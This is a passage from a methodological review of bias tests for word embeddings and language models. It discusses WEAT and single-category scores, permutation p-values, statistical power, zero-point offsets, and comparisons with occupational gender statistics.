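The published formulas for both tests count only results strictly larger than the observed one. In this example, no division gives more than 0.06, so the formula gives p = 0, which would mean that chance could never produce such a gap. The text of the 2017 paper uses the "observed (or greater)" difference, which is the better rule. Cosines from real embeddings have many decimal places, so two different divisions rarely tie. But the observed division always ties with itself, and leaving it out lowers the p-value here by 1/70.

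### One tail or two

The choice between a one-tailed and a two-tailed test matters more for the single-category score than for the WEAT. Most of the original WEAT word lists came from psychological studies with a known result, so researchers had an expected direction to test. But they usually calculate a single-category score to find out which way a word leans. If they look at the sign first and then test only in that direction, they will get a false positive about 10 per cent of the time instead of 5.

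The Level 2 formula of Wolfe and colleagues is one-tailed and counts only larger values. Read literally, it could never make a lean towards B significant, yet they also report some negative scores as significant. They report a significant score of 0.94 for old people's names, measured with eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words. A t-test, which approximates the permutation test, gives a p-value of about .03 with one tail but about .06 with two. The evidence that old names are pleasant in their own right is therefore weaker than the size of the score suggests.

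A one-tailed test can also miss a reversed bias. George, Chew and Needell (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings*, tried to weaken stereotypes by swapping gendered words in the training text. They trained the embedding ten times and repeated the WEAT for mathematics and arts each time. The lowest effect size was −1.06, so in that run the stereotype had reversed and was as strong as the original one in the 2017 paper. The highest one-tailed p-value was .982, which could be misread as showing no bias, but its two-tailed equivalent is about .036.

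### List length and sampled permutations

With eight words on each side, there are 12,870 possible divisions, so the smallest possible one-tailed p-value is 1/12,870, or about .00008. A p-value this small means that the two groups are completely separated. In George and colleagues' unmodified embeddings, the test of male and female names with career and home words gave this p-value in all ten trainings, while the effect size varied from 1.73 to 1.79. They therefore interpret the WEAT p-value as a measure of separation instead of statistical significance: 0 for perfect separation, .5 for none, and 1 for perfect separation in the opposite direction.

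A computer can go through 12,870 divisions in an instant, but with 25 words on each side there are about 126 trillion. Software therefore shuffles the labels at random, often 10,000 times, and estimates the p-value as the share of shuffles that match or exceed the real result. For a true p-value of .05, the estimate has a standard error of about .002, which is precise enough for most purposes. If none of the 10,000 shuffles reaches the real result, the researcher should report a p-value below .0001, not zero. Researchers often rule out a zero by counting the real arrangement as one of the shuffles.

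Longer lists also make a lean easier to detect. The next table uses the t-test approximation, a two-tailed threshold of .05 and scores based on the total sample standard deviation.

| Attribute words on each side | Possible divisions | Score needed for significance | Score with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.96 | 1.2 |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 2.4 × 10³⁷ | 0.35 | 0.49 |

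The last column shows statistical power, the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. Wolfe and colleagues require at least eight words in each group to represent a concept adequately, but a test with eight words on each side has only about a 15 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.5, conventionally called medium. With 25 words on each side, the chance is about 41 per cent.

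### What PsychWordVec does

The R package PsychWordVec (version 2023.9) runs a single-category test when the user enters only one list of target words. By default, it uses 10,000 random shuffles and reports a two-tailed p-value, which its manual recommends as more conservative than the one-tailed value in the 2017 paper. The single-category test always uses random shuffles, but with two lists the package runs an exact test if the user requests more shuffles than there are ways to divide the target words. Two lists of eight words can be divided in 12,870 ways, so the default is slightly too low to trigger the exact test.

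Using the within-group standard deviation instead of the default total standard deviation changes only the WEAT effect size. According to the manual, the package counts only shuffles whose difference exceeds the observed one, so it can return a p-value of exactly zero. The sampling works well in practice. In the manual's rerun of the mathematics and arts test, 173 of 10,000 shuffles gave a larger difference, for a p-value of .0173, compared with the published .018.

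The package returns one p-value for the overall effect, not one for each target word. The manual's single-category example uses 21 occupations at once, from "architect" to "nurse". As with any score for a set of words, male and female leanings can cancel out. A researcher who wants a p-value for "nurse" can enter that word alone.

Not every package makes this as easy. *Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT)*, a GESIS Methods Hub tutorial on another R package, sweater, shows a dedicated resampling function for the WEAT. Its example with a single list of occupations uses a different measure, relative norm distance, and the output includes an effect size and a plot but no significance test.

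### Related words and long vocabularies

Researchers choose attribute words because they fit a concept, and the words on a list often resemble one another. The permutation test treats "he", "him" and "his" as separate pieces of evidence about a word's gender association, although they provide much less evidence than three independent words would.

Suppose each of the eight attribute words in the worked example has a near-synonym with the same cosine, and the researcher adds all eight synonyms to the lists. The synonyms add no information, and the population version of the score is still 1.60. But there are now 12,870 divisions, of which only six match the observed difference, so the one-tailed p-value falls from .029 to .0005. Padding a list with synonyms therefore creates false confidence. Words added to increase power have to cover different parts of the concept.

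A small p-value also doesn't show why the labels matter. An offset caused by word frequency can make the scores of neutral words significant, and running the same test on control words would show how often that happens.

Researchers who test a whole vocabulary will find many false positives. If they score 10,000 words that have no real lean, about 500 will be significant at the .05 level on average. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. But with eight attribute words on each side, the smallest possible two-tailed p-value is 2/12,870, so no word can pass the correction when more than 321 are tested. Longer attribute lists raise that limit, but 10,000 shuffles can't distinguish p-values below about .0001, which is the corrected threshold for 500 words. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of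 false positives among the significant results. It suits a vocabulary search better, since a few mistakes among many findings are tolerable.

These corrections don't remove the dependence between the tests. All the words share the same attribute lists, so one badly chosen attribute word can shift thousands of scores in the same direction. False positives then occur together, so their number in any one study may be far above or below 500.

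### When a score is not significant

Many researchers treat a non-significant score as evidence of neutrality. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025), a study of masked language models (which predict missing words), calls this standard practice and follows it. It also classes a significant score as unbiased if gender explains less than 1 per cent of the variation.

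The second rule is sensible because it sets a limit below which an effect is too small to matter. The first rule treats a lack of evidence of bias as evidence of no bias. In the ML-EAT, a score of 0.60 with 25 attribute words on each side was significant, while a score of 0.63 with eight was not. It would be odd to call the target that scored 0.63 neutral and the one that scored 0.60 biased.

One improvement is to report the smallest effect that the test could reliably have detected. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a study of biases in large language models, lists the smallest effects it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting at various sample sizes. For a single-category test with eight attribute words on each side, the smallest score detectable at that rate is about 1.2, so a non-significant result rules out very little.

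To show that a score is close to zero, a researcher needs an equivalence test. The usual version uses two one-tailed tests against limits set in advance, and a score passes if its whole 90 per cent confidence interval lies between those limits. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) applied this test to the language model Gemma 4, using 13 word pairs and limits of ±0.15 nats (a logarithmic unit for comparing probabilities). None of the ten conditions passed. In eight of them, the interval lay entirely below −0.15, so the model had a definite bias in one direction.

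Single-category scores would rarely pass such a test either. With limits of ±0.2, the conventional size of a small effect, passing would require about 136 attribute words on each side, even if the observed score were exactly zero. Few word lists are that long. With ordinary lists, a researcher can usually conclude only that the direction is uncertain.

### Uncertainty in the vectors themselves

The permutation test treats the word vectors as fixed, but they are estimated from a limited amount of text, and training usually involves random choices. George and colleagues trained unmodified GloVe ten times on the same text with the same settings. For mathematics and arts, the WEAT p-value ranged from .016 to .144, with a median of .041, and the effect size ranged from 0.57 to 1.08. A researcher who trained the embedding once could therefore have reported either a significant stereotype or no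 significant one. Single-category scores use the same cosines as the WEAT, so they should vary between trainings too.

*Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* (Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2024) points out that shuffling or resampling words captures uncertainty about the choice of words, but not about the counts behind each vector, which are small when text is sparse. GloVe, the embedding method it studies, learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context. If the context vectors are fixed, finding a word's own vector becomes an ordinary regression, with a standard formula for its uncertainty. The paper's method, GloVe-V, uses this formula to draw many plausible versions of each vector, and the researcher can recalculate any score from them. The resulting intervals are wider for rare words than for common ones.

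They tried this on American English texts from 1900 to 1999. The WEAT effect size was higher for gender and career than for gender and mathematics (p < .001) or gender and science (p = .11). Only the first difference was significant, so the ranking of the three biases was partly uncertain. The method also let them keep rare surnames in a measure of anti-Asian bias. Using only the most frequent surnames exaggerated the bias, probably because many belonged to historical figures such as Mao.

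GloVe-V works only for GloVe and requires the original co-occurrence counts. It also requires that a word occur with more different context words than the vector has dimensions. In a relatively small collection of New York Times articles, only 36 per cent of words met this condition with 300 dimensions, against 96 per cent with 50. Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, add that GloVe-V ignores part of the uncertainty because it treats the context vectors as fixed.

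Their Bayesian alternative treats both kinds of vector as unknown and draws repeated samples of the whole embedding. In simulations with known answers, its 90 per cent intervals for the probability that two words occur together contained the true value about 90 per cent of the time. With large amounts of data, the intervals from a faster, widely used approximation did so only about 80 to 85 per cent of the time. The sampling method also gives a distribution for every cosine, and hence for a single-category score, though Yrjänäinen and colleagues did not apply it to bias tests. It still takes a lot of computation, so for speeches in the US Congress they limited the vocabulary to the 5,000 most common words.

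### Alternatives to averaging the cosines

The WEAT averages each target word's cosines before the test. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) argue in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* that this discards the scatter among individual cosines and makes the results look too certain. They simulated 16 target words and 16 attribute words with no bias, drawing every cosine at random from the same distribution. One sample had an effect size of 1.27 and a low p-value. They report that about 38 per cent of 10,000 simulations gave an effect size at least as extreme.

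That percentage can't be right for the simulation they describe. With eight random values in each group, an effect size of 1.27 or more in either direction should occur less than 1 per cent of the time. Averaging also doesn't invalidate the permutation test here. The 16 averages are themselves random draws from one distribution, so shuffling them gives the correct rate of false positives.

Their objection doesn't affect the score for one word, whose test shuffles the individual cosines, but it has more force for the set-level score. A set with one very pleasant name and seven neutral ones can have the same average cosines as a set of eight mildly pleasant names, and the permutation test then gives both sets the same result. The test also treats the target names as fixed, so a significant result may not extend to other names of the same kind.

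Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak instead use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates each target word's average distance from stereotypical attributes, from attributes belonging to other stereotypes, and from two lists of control words. The model assumes that the averages for individual words vary around an overall average, which steadies the estimates for words with little data. They got fairly wide intervals and, for most of the short lists, found no strong reason to claim a systematic bias.

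In an embedding trained on Reddit posts, gender words had a cosine of roughly 0.4 with both the occupations stereotypically linked to their gender and those linked to the opposite gender, but only about 0.1 with the control words. A single-category score would not show that the gender words were closer to both sets of occupations than to the control words.

Treating each cosine as a separate observation can also mislead. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of embedding models for job recommendations, first compared models by pooling the cosines between men's and women's biographies, up to 290 million pairs for one profession. The paper describes this test as invalid because each biography appears in thousands of pairs, so the effective sample is far smaller than the number of cosines. It instead uses a bootstrap, resampling whole professions with replacement 2,000 times,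 to obtain a confidence interval for the average difference between models.

The same caution applies to word lists. Eight target words and 16 attribute words give 128 cosines, but these are not independent because they come from only 24 words. The hierarchical model allows for a target word that is close to every attribute word, but not for an attribute word that is close to every target word, so its intervals may still be too narrow. For a set-level score, a bootstrap that resamples target words and attribute words separately would allow for both kinds of word. It would still be rough with only eight words on a list, and like the permutation test, it would ignore any uncertainty in the vectors.

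## Occupations, first names and traits scored one word at a time

Caliskan and colleagues devised the single-category score to test whether word vectors reflect facts about society. They scored the GloVe vectors of 50 occupation words against eight female and eight male terms, then compared the scores with US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the percentage of women in each occupation in 2015. The correlation was 0.90.

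A WEAT could not have answered this question, because it needs two opposing sets of targets and there was only one list of occupations. The researchers could have split the list into men's jobs and women's jobs, but then they would have been assuming the associations they wanted to measure. They would also have had only one effect size for the whole list, when they needed a score for each occupation to compare with the 50 percentages.

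### Fifty occupations and fifty names

GloVe has vectors only for single words, while many official job titles have several. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues therefore shortened titles to a broader word, such as "engineer" for "chemical engineer", and dropped those they could not shorten. The resulting list includes precise words such as "plumber" and "hygienist" but also vague ones such as "worker", "specialist" and "officer". The researchers repeated the scoring with word2vec vectors trained on Google News, and the two sets of occupation scores correlated at 0.88, so the pattern is not specific to GloVe.

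The researchers also scored 50 first names that Americans give to both girls and boys. Using 1990 census data, they grouped names into ten-point bands by the percentage of people with the name who were female, and chose the most popular names in each band. Because some names are also ordinary words ("Will", for example), they removed the 20 per cent of names whose vectors were furthest from the average name vector. The scores correlated at 0.84 with the percentage female. The researchers suggest that the age of the census data may explain why this correlation is lower than the one for occupations.

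R-universe's *Replication Replication*, a documentation page for the R package cbn, repeats the name study with Social Security records for 1932 to 2012, because it was unclear how the percentages in the original graph came from the census data. The correlation between the scores and the records was 0.86. R-universe's *Alternative Statistics* uses the association differences without dividing them by the standard deviation and gives 0.85, so the division hardly affected the correlation.

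In the replication, "Courtney" scored 1.11 towards the female terms, "Kelly" 0.99, "Jamie" 0.08 and "Jesse" −0.62. The score for "Jamie" indicates an evenly split name only if a score of zero corresponds to an even split.

### What a high correlation proves

A correlation of 0.90 shows that the score ranks occupations well. If scores and percentages both roughly follow a bell curve, the score puts two randomly chosen occupations in the right order about 86 per cent of the time.

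As with the ratings in the Sora study, the correlation doesn't show that zero is in the right place. If three jobs with 20, 50 and 80 per cent women score −0.6, 0 and +0.6, subtracting 0.8 from every score leaves the correlation at 1 but makes all three jobs lean male. Any claim that two groups of words lean the same way depends on the zero point, so a correlation can't support it.

A better check is to find the percentage of women at which the trend line crosses a score of zero. The scatter plots in the 2017 paper mark zero on the vertical axis, but Caliskan and colleagues report only the correlations and p-values, not the crossing point. One can calculate it from five summary figures. Let x̄ and s̄ be the mean percentage and the mean score, SDx and SDs their standard deviations, and r the correlation. The line that predicts the score from the percentage crosses zero at

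x̄ − (s̄ ÷ r) × (SDx ÷ SDs)

In an invented example, occupations average 45 per cent women (standard deviation 30 points), their scores average −0.3 (standard deviation 0.8), and the two correlate at 0.90. The fitted line then reaches a score of zero at 57.5 per cent women. An evenly split job would typically score as slightly male, either because the vectors have an offset or because people write about such jobs as if men did them.

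The result also depends on the direction of the regression. WEFAT predicts the percentage from the score, and its regression line gives x̄ − r × s̄ × (SDx ÷ SDs) at a score of zero, or 55.1 per cent in this example. The two answers are close because the correlation is high. With a correlation of 0.50, they would be 67.5 and 50.6 per cent. A weak correlation pulls every predicted percentage towards the average, so the second figure could be close to 50 even if the zero point were badly misplaced.

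The sign of a score is more reliable when the score is far from zero. R-universe gives 95 per cent bootstrap intervals for the undivided differences of the six most female occupations. "Nurse" is closer to the female terms by 0.177 (interval 0.116 to 0.224) and "therapist" by 0.104 (0.045 to 0.146). If both figures included an offset of 0.05 towards the female terms, removing it would leave "nurse" clearly female, but the interval for "therapist" would include zero.

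### British occupations

*Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) compares the gender associations of 62 occupations with official UK figures. The vectors are again GloVe, but trained on Wikipedia and newswire text. The correlation between an occupation's gender association and its share of men was 0.57, though the paper later gives it as 53 per cent. Both figures are well below 0.90.

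Ambiguous words may account for part of the difference. "Secretary" was among the occupations most associated with men, probably because newswire text often mentions secretaries of state and secretaries-general. Other differences include the country, the list of jobs and the gender terms, which came from the LIWC, a standard psychological dictionary.

Sutton and colleagues measured each occupation's closeness to male terms and to female terms separately, and the two correlated at 0.70. An occupation close to "he" is usually also close to "she", perhaps because some job words occur more often in writing about people. The association difference removes this general closeness and leaves a much smaller remainder. A job could therefore be closer to female terms than most jobs are and still have a male score.

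Sutton and colleagues also measure closeness slightly differently from usual, which can move the zero point. They average the male vectors, rescale the average to length 1, and take its cosine with the occupation. The usual association difference uses the mean of the separate cosines, which equals the cosine with the average vector multiplied by that vector's length before rescaling. That length is greater when the words in the set are more similar to one another. Suppose a job has a cosine of 0.30 with both average vectors, whose lengths are 0.7 for the male terms and 0.8 for the female ones. The job is neutral by their measure, but its mean cosines are 0.21 and 0.24, so the usual score leans female only because the female terms are more similar to one another.

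Sutton and colleagues then tried to remove gender from the vectors by deleting the direction from "herself" to "himself". The correlation with the employment figures fell to 0.178 and was no longer significant (p = .167). But with 62 occupations, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.41, so a moderate correlation may remain.

The same paper contains an example of the pattern that a WEAT effect size hides. European American and African American names were both closer to words for positive emotions than to words for negative ones, and European American names more so. Male and female names were also both closer to the positive words. The paper had no control words, so most words in these vectors might score as positive.

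### Children's and adults' language

For *Gender Stereotypes in Natural Language*, Charlesworth, Yang and colleagues (2021) collected more than 65 million words in seven bodies of text: speech by young children, parents' speech to them, adult telephone conversations, and books and film or television scripts for each age group. They trained separate word vectors on each with fastText. Adult books, mostly published before 1923, supplied about 40 million of the words.

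Charlesworth and colleagues began with four well-known associations. Averaged over the seven sources, the WEAT effect sizes were 0.76 for women with home and men with work, 0.55 for women with reading and men with mathematics, 0.53 for women with good and men with bad, and 0.44 for women with arts and men with science. They also scored each side separately, because a WEAT effect can come almost entirely from one side.

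#### A different divisor

Their single-category score, which they call SC-WEAT, is not the same as the 2017 score. If T is the set of target words (such as "house", "home", "baby" and "family") and A and B are the male and female terms, it is

mean of s(t, A, B) over all t in T ÷ standard deviation of s(t, A, B) over all t in T

The SC-WEAT score divides by the spread across the target words, whereas the 2017 score and Level 2 of the ML-EAT divide by the spread across the attribute words. The SC-WEAT score is therefore large when all the home words are closer to the same gender's terms by similar amounts, and it has no upper limit. If the four words were closer to the female terms by 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.04 (invented figures), the mean would be 0.04, the population standard deviation 0.014 and the magnitude of the score 2.83.

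For a two-tailed significance test, they shuffled the 13 male and 13 female terms 1,000 times and used the standard deviation of the shuffled scores as the standard error. They tested the four WEATs in the same way, and their standard errors were about 0.4 in every source, whether the source had 2 million words or 40 million. A small collection of scripts therefore counted about as much as a thousand books when they averaged across sources.

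#### The chosen stereotypes, side by side

Charlesworth and colleagues found that both sides contributed to the four WEAT results, with scores of approximately equal size. Home, arts, reading and good words were closer to the female terms, while work, science, mathematics and bad words were closer to the male ones. The usual reading of a WEAT result as two opposite associations was therefore correct in these cases, and they went on to report only the WEAT results.

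Their statement that each side "always" leaned in the stereotypical direction can be true only of the averages. The WEAT effect size was negative in four of the 28 combinations of source and stereotype. In children's films and television, for example, it was −0.44 for arts and science. The WEAT numerator equals the male lean of science minus the male lean of arts, so it can't be negative if science leans male and arts leans female. At least one side must have leaned against the stereotype in that source.

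#### Traits

They next scored personality traits, which have no natural opposing set. They started with a list of 627 and kept the 170 that occurred in at least five of the seven sources. They grouped each trait with five synonyms to reduce ambiguity ("frank" is also a man's name). On average across the sources, 76 per cent of the traits leaned female and 24 per cent male. The most female were "retiring", "pleasant" and "affectionate", and the most male were "strong", "serious" and "frank". Most individual scores were not significant.

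Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that writers and speakers treat men as the default and therefore describe women more often. This claim concerns where zero falls on the scale. As general support for the scores, they report correlations of 0.72 with adults' judgements of how masculine or feminine 23 of the traits are, and 0.50 with children's judgements of 20. These correlations support the ranking of the traits, but they would be the same wherever zero fell. Surprisingly, "ambitious" and "competitive", which people usually stereotype as masculine, are both on the female side.

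The reported 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of female traits is 69 to 83 per cent. This interval assumes that the traits are independent, although all 170 scores depend on the same 26 gender terms.

#### Occupations

Of 306 occupation titles, 82 occurred in at least one source, and 62 per cent of those leaned male. The sources and gender terms were the same as for the traits, so an offset that pushed every word towards women can't explain both results. The contrast between traits and occupations is therefore more believable than either percentage alone, although an offset could still differ between adjectives and nouns.

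Charlesworth and colleagues note that the 62 per cent agrees with the male share of the workforce in 1998, which they give as 60 per cent. But this compares a share of job titles with a share of workers. If most women worked in a few large occupations, most occupations could be mostly male even in an evenly split workforce. The male lean also came from the books, where the average score was 0.20 towards men. The average was about 0.07 towards women in speech and close to zero in film and television.

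They classed a score beyond ±0.1 as meaningful, and 79 per cent of the occupations passed. They scored each title alone, without synonyms, and a single word has no spread across target words, so it is unclear how they calculated the scores. If they used the 2017 divisor, 13 terms per gender would give a standard error of about 0.39 in one source. On average, a title occurred in about four sources, which reduces the standard error to about 0.2. Roughly 60 per cent of titles with no gender lean would then score beyond ±0.1 by chance, so the 79 per cent is weak evidence of a gender lean. The 44 per cent that scored beyond ±0.3 are better evidence, since only about 15 per cent would do so by chance.

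The scores correlated at 0.53 with the percentage of men in each job in 1998, and at 0.46 in the speech of the children, whose average age was about three. With a correlation of 0.53, the score would put two jobs in the right order about 68 per cent of the time, so the sign of any one job's score is unreliable. "Sheriff", "butcher", "dentist" and "programmer" came out on the female side, and "bookkeeper" on the male side. Such errors would occur in both directions even if zero were correctly placed, so we can't tell from these examples whether zero is misplaced, or in which direction.

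### Newer models and labour data from 2025

Language models that write text can be compared more directly with workforce figures, because one can count how many of their invented workers are women. A figure of 50 per cent means that half of them are. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, did this with OLMo 3, an open model whose developer has released versions from successive stages of training. They collected 9,600 stories from four versions, using prompts that named one of 15 occupations but not the character's gender. A second model classified the gender of each main character. On stories whose prompts did state the gender, it was correct 90.5 per cent of the time.

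The first version of the model had learned only to predict text. The developer then trained it in three stages, first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally on tasks with checkable solutions. The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times those in the first version after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the odds rose 3.14 times, a job with women in half of the first version's stories would have them in 76 per cent, and a job with women in 10 per cent would have them in 26 per cent. Carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that training raised the share of women across occupations but the stereotypes persisted.

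Gadhia and colleagues compared the model's percentages with US figures for 2025 and found that it wrote about women more often than their share of the workforce would suggest in all but the most male-dominated jobs. A correlation with the labour data could stay high despite such a shift, because it reflects how the occupations rank and not where the zero point lies. The researchers had chosen some of the 15 occupations because the first version tended to write about women in these mostly male jobs, which could exaggerate the result. But that version showed the same excess for nearly all of the 84 occupations they had considered.

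The midpoint can also be a neutral rating from people instead of an evenly split workforce. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) compares language models with US labour statistics and with people's ratings of how male or female they consider 106 occupations. It converts the ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, into percentages, so that a rating of 4 becomes 50 per cent. A job could have equal numbers of men and women and still have a rating well above 4. The ratings might be the better standard for studying stereotypes, but checking vectors against facts, as the 2017 study did, requires the labour statistics.

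In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison for first names to the internal vectors of four language models, including Llama 3.1 and an earlier OLMo. They averaged each name's vector over a fixed set of Wikipedia sentences and measured its position along a direction from male to female. Across 470 names, these positions correlated significantly with the share of women among people with each name in Social Security data.

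An and colleagues also used these positions to predict whether more than half of the people with a name were women. With logistic regression, the accuracy ranged from 68 per cent for Mistral to 81 per cent for OLMo. These accuracies don't test the zero point, because logistic regression fits its own cut-off to the training examples. If every name had moved by the same amount towards the female end, the cut-off would have moved too, and the accuracy would have stayed the same. To test zero, they would have had to fix the cut-off there in advance.

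Plotting each item against a zero line has the same limitation when there is nothing neutral to compare it with. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses such a plot for 20 "agentic" job postings, which stress qualities such as drive and independence, and 20 "communal" ones, which stress cooperation and care. In embedding models from the Gemma and Qwen3 families, the agentic postings generally scored higher than the communal ones and fell on the male side of zero. The WEAT effect sizes ranged from 1.01 to 1.45. The paper concludes that agentic postings are closer to the male terms than communal ones are, a comparison that doesn't depend on where zero falls.

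## The ten original tests split into their two sides

Each of the ten WEATs that Caliskan and colleagues ran in 2017 compared two target sets. Wolfe and colleagues scored each set separately with their Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT), using the same word lists and GloVe vectors. All ten WEAT effect sizes were significant and above 1, but the separate scores fall into five different patterns. Only two of the tests show the pattern that most readers of a WEAT would expect, with each target set significantly closer to a different attribute set.

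### Three levels of detail

The test of musical instruments and weapons shows how the ML-EAT works. Level 1 is the ordinary WEAT, and its effect size is 1.53. Level 2 gives each set its own single-category score, 1.15 for instruments and −0.59 for weapons, so instruments are closer to the pleasant words and weapons to the unpleasant ones.

Level 3 lists the average cosines, with standard deviations. Instruments average 0.11 with the pleasant words and 0.05 with the unpleasant ones, while weapons average 0.12 and 0.16. Weapons are about as close to the pleasant words as instruments are, so the whole difference between the two sets comes from the unpleasant words. Neither the WEAT effect size nor the two Level 2 scores can show this.

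### Four directions and nine patterns

Wolfe and colleagues sort the Level 2 results into patterns. A target set counts as associated with an attribute if its score is significant and at least 0.2 in size. Each target set can therefore be associated with A, with B or with neither, which gives three times three, or nine, possible patterns. They group these into four directions:

- **Divergent** (two patterns): X and Y are associated with different attributes. In the AB-divergent pattern, X goes with A and Y with B. In the BA-divergent pattern, it is the other way round.
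- **Uniform** (two patterns): both target sets are associated with A, or both with B.
- **Singular** (four patterns): only one target set is associated with an attribute. AX-singular, for example, means that X is associated with A while Y is associated with neither.
- **Non-directional** (one pattern): neither target set is associated with either attribute.

The uniform and singular directions are the two forms of one-directional bias. A positive WEAT effect size rules out only the BA-divergent pattern, in which X leans towards B and Y towards A.

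The minimum size of 0.2 makes no difference in practice, so the labels depend entirely on significance. In a one-tailed test, a score has to reach about 0.47 to be significant with 25 attribute words on each side, and about 0.82 with eight. A score of 0.2 would be significant only with about 135 or more words on each side.

### The ten results

An asterisk marks the scores that Wolfe and colleagues report as significant at Level 2. Positive scores indicate a stronger association with A, and negative scores a stronger association with B.

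| Targets (X / Y) | Attributes (A / B) | Words in each attribute set | WEAT effect size | Score for X | Score for Y | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 1.50 | 0.60* | −0.69* | AB-divergent |
| Instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 1.53 | 1.15* | −0.59* | AB-divergent |
| European American / African American names (32 each) | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 1.40 | 0.46 | −0.31 | Non-directional |
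| European American / African American names (16 each) | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 1.49 | 0.35 | −0.39 | Non-directional |
| The same 16 names each | Pleasant / unpleasant | 8 | 1.28 | 1.12* | 0.63 | AX-singular |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 8 | 1.81 | 0.31 | −1.39* | BY-singular |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female terms | 8 | 1.05 | 0.38 | −0.33 | Non-directional |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 8 | 1.23 | 0.83* | −0.05 | AX-singular |
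| Mental / physical illness | Temporary / permanent | 7 | 1.38 | −0.65 | −1.20* | BY-singular |
| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 8 | 1.21 | 1.09* | 0.94* | A-uniform |

Four of the WEAT effect sizes are 0.01 lower than those published in 2017, a difference that rounding can explain.

The two divergent results come from the tests of flowers and instruments, which Caliskan and colleagues included because biases such as a dislike of insects raise no social concern. None of the eight tests of social attitudes had two significant leanings in opposite directions. Wolfe and colleagues consider this notable because discussions of WEAT results often suggest such opposite leanings.

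If we count the signs of the scores and ignore their significance, the two target sets lean in opposite directions in seven of the ten tests and in the same direction in the other three. Those three are the tests of young and old names, of mental and physical illness, and of European American and African American names with the short attribute lists. The significance labels mark only one of them as uniform, because in the other two only one score was significant.

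### Where the two sides differ

The table gives the average cosines used to compute these scores. Its last column is the gap between the two averages, which is the numerator of the set-level score.

| Target set | Cosine with A | Cosine with B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young names (pleasant / unpleasant) | 0.20 | 0.11 | +0.09 |
| Old names | 0.07 | 0.02 | +0.05 |
| Male names (career / family) | 0.18 | 0.16 | +0.02 |
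| Female names | 0.09 | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| European American names (8 pleasant / 8 unpleasant) | 0.18 | 0.10 | +0.08 |
| African American names | 0.02 | 0.00 | +0.02 |
| Mathematics (male / female terms) | 0.10 | 0.09 | +0.01 |
| Arts | 0.23 | 0.24 | −0.01 |

#### Young and old names

Young names and old names, such as "Ethel" and "Mortimer", are both closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, by 0.09 for young names and 0.05 for old names. Old names are further than young names from both word lists. Their average cosine with the unpleasant words is 0.02, compared with 0.11 for young names.

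The two sets' Level 2 scores, 1.09 and 0.94, are more alike than their gaps. The gap for young names is nearly twice as large, but their cosines also vary more across attribute words, so dividing by that variation removes most of the difference.

#### Career and family

In this test, which has the largest effect size of the ten (1.81), female names such as "Amy" and "Donna" are much closer to family words than to career words. Male names such as "John" and "Greg" are about equally close to both. The female names account for 0.14 of the 0.16 difference between the two groups' associations. The results therefore support one part of the usual summary, that the vectors link women with families, but not the other part, that they link men with careers.

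However, this reading assumes that a gap of zero is neutral. If names in general leaned towards family words with a gap of −0.06, the midpoint between the two gaps, male names would be 0.08 on the career side of that baseline and female names 0.08 on the family side, and the usual summary would be correct. The ML-EAT has no control words, so it can't rule this out.

#### European American and African American names

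The second and third tests of race use the same 32 names, but the second has 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words and the third has eight of each. African American names scored −0.39, on the unpleasant side, with the long lists and +0.63, on the pleasant side, with the short ones. European American names also moved towards the pleasant words, from 0.35 to 1.12. The undivided gaps rose by about 0.05 for European American names and 0.03 for African American names. Most of this shift is common to both sets of names, so it cancels in the WEAT, whose effect size fell only from 1.49 to 1.28.

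This is a real example of an offset that comes from the attribute words. Six of the eight pleasant words on the short list are also on the long one, but only one of the eight unpleasant words, "evil", is on both. The long list contains words such as "murder", "jail" and "poverty", while the short one has general terms such as "awful", "nasty" and "terrible". African American names may appear more often in texts about crime or poverty than in texts that use "awful". Whatever the reason, "unpleasant" means different things in different tests, so a score of zero does too.

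In all three tests, the average cosines of the African American names lie between −0.01 and 0.02. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that these names rarely appear in the training text, so their vectors have little connection with words of either kind. They conclude that training on more representative text might reduce the bias, and would be better than aggressively removing material.

This is plausible, but they didn't report how often the names occur. Caliskan and colleagues had dropped the African American names that were too rare in the corpus, so the remaining ones are not the rarest. More text about a group could also contain more stereotypes about it.

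#### Mental and physical illness

The words for mental illness and physical illness are both closer to the permanent words than to the temporary ones, with gaps of −0.05 and −0.14 respectively. The WEAT effect size of 1.38 hides this, because it suggests that mental illness is associated with the temporary words and physical illness with the permanent ones. The word lists also make the test hard to interpret. The words for mental illness include "sad" and "gloomy", which describe ordinary moods, and the permanent words include "chronic", which people use mostly of diseases. The test has only six words in each target set and seven in each attribute set, fewer than the eight that Wolfe and colleagues require.

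### An effect size of 1.05 from gaps of 0.01

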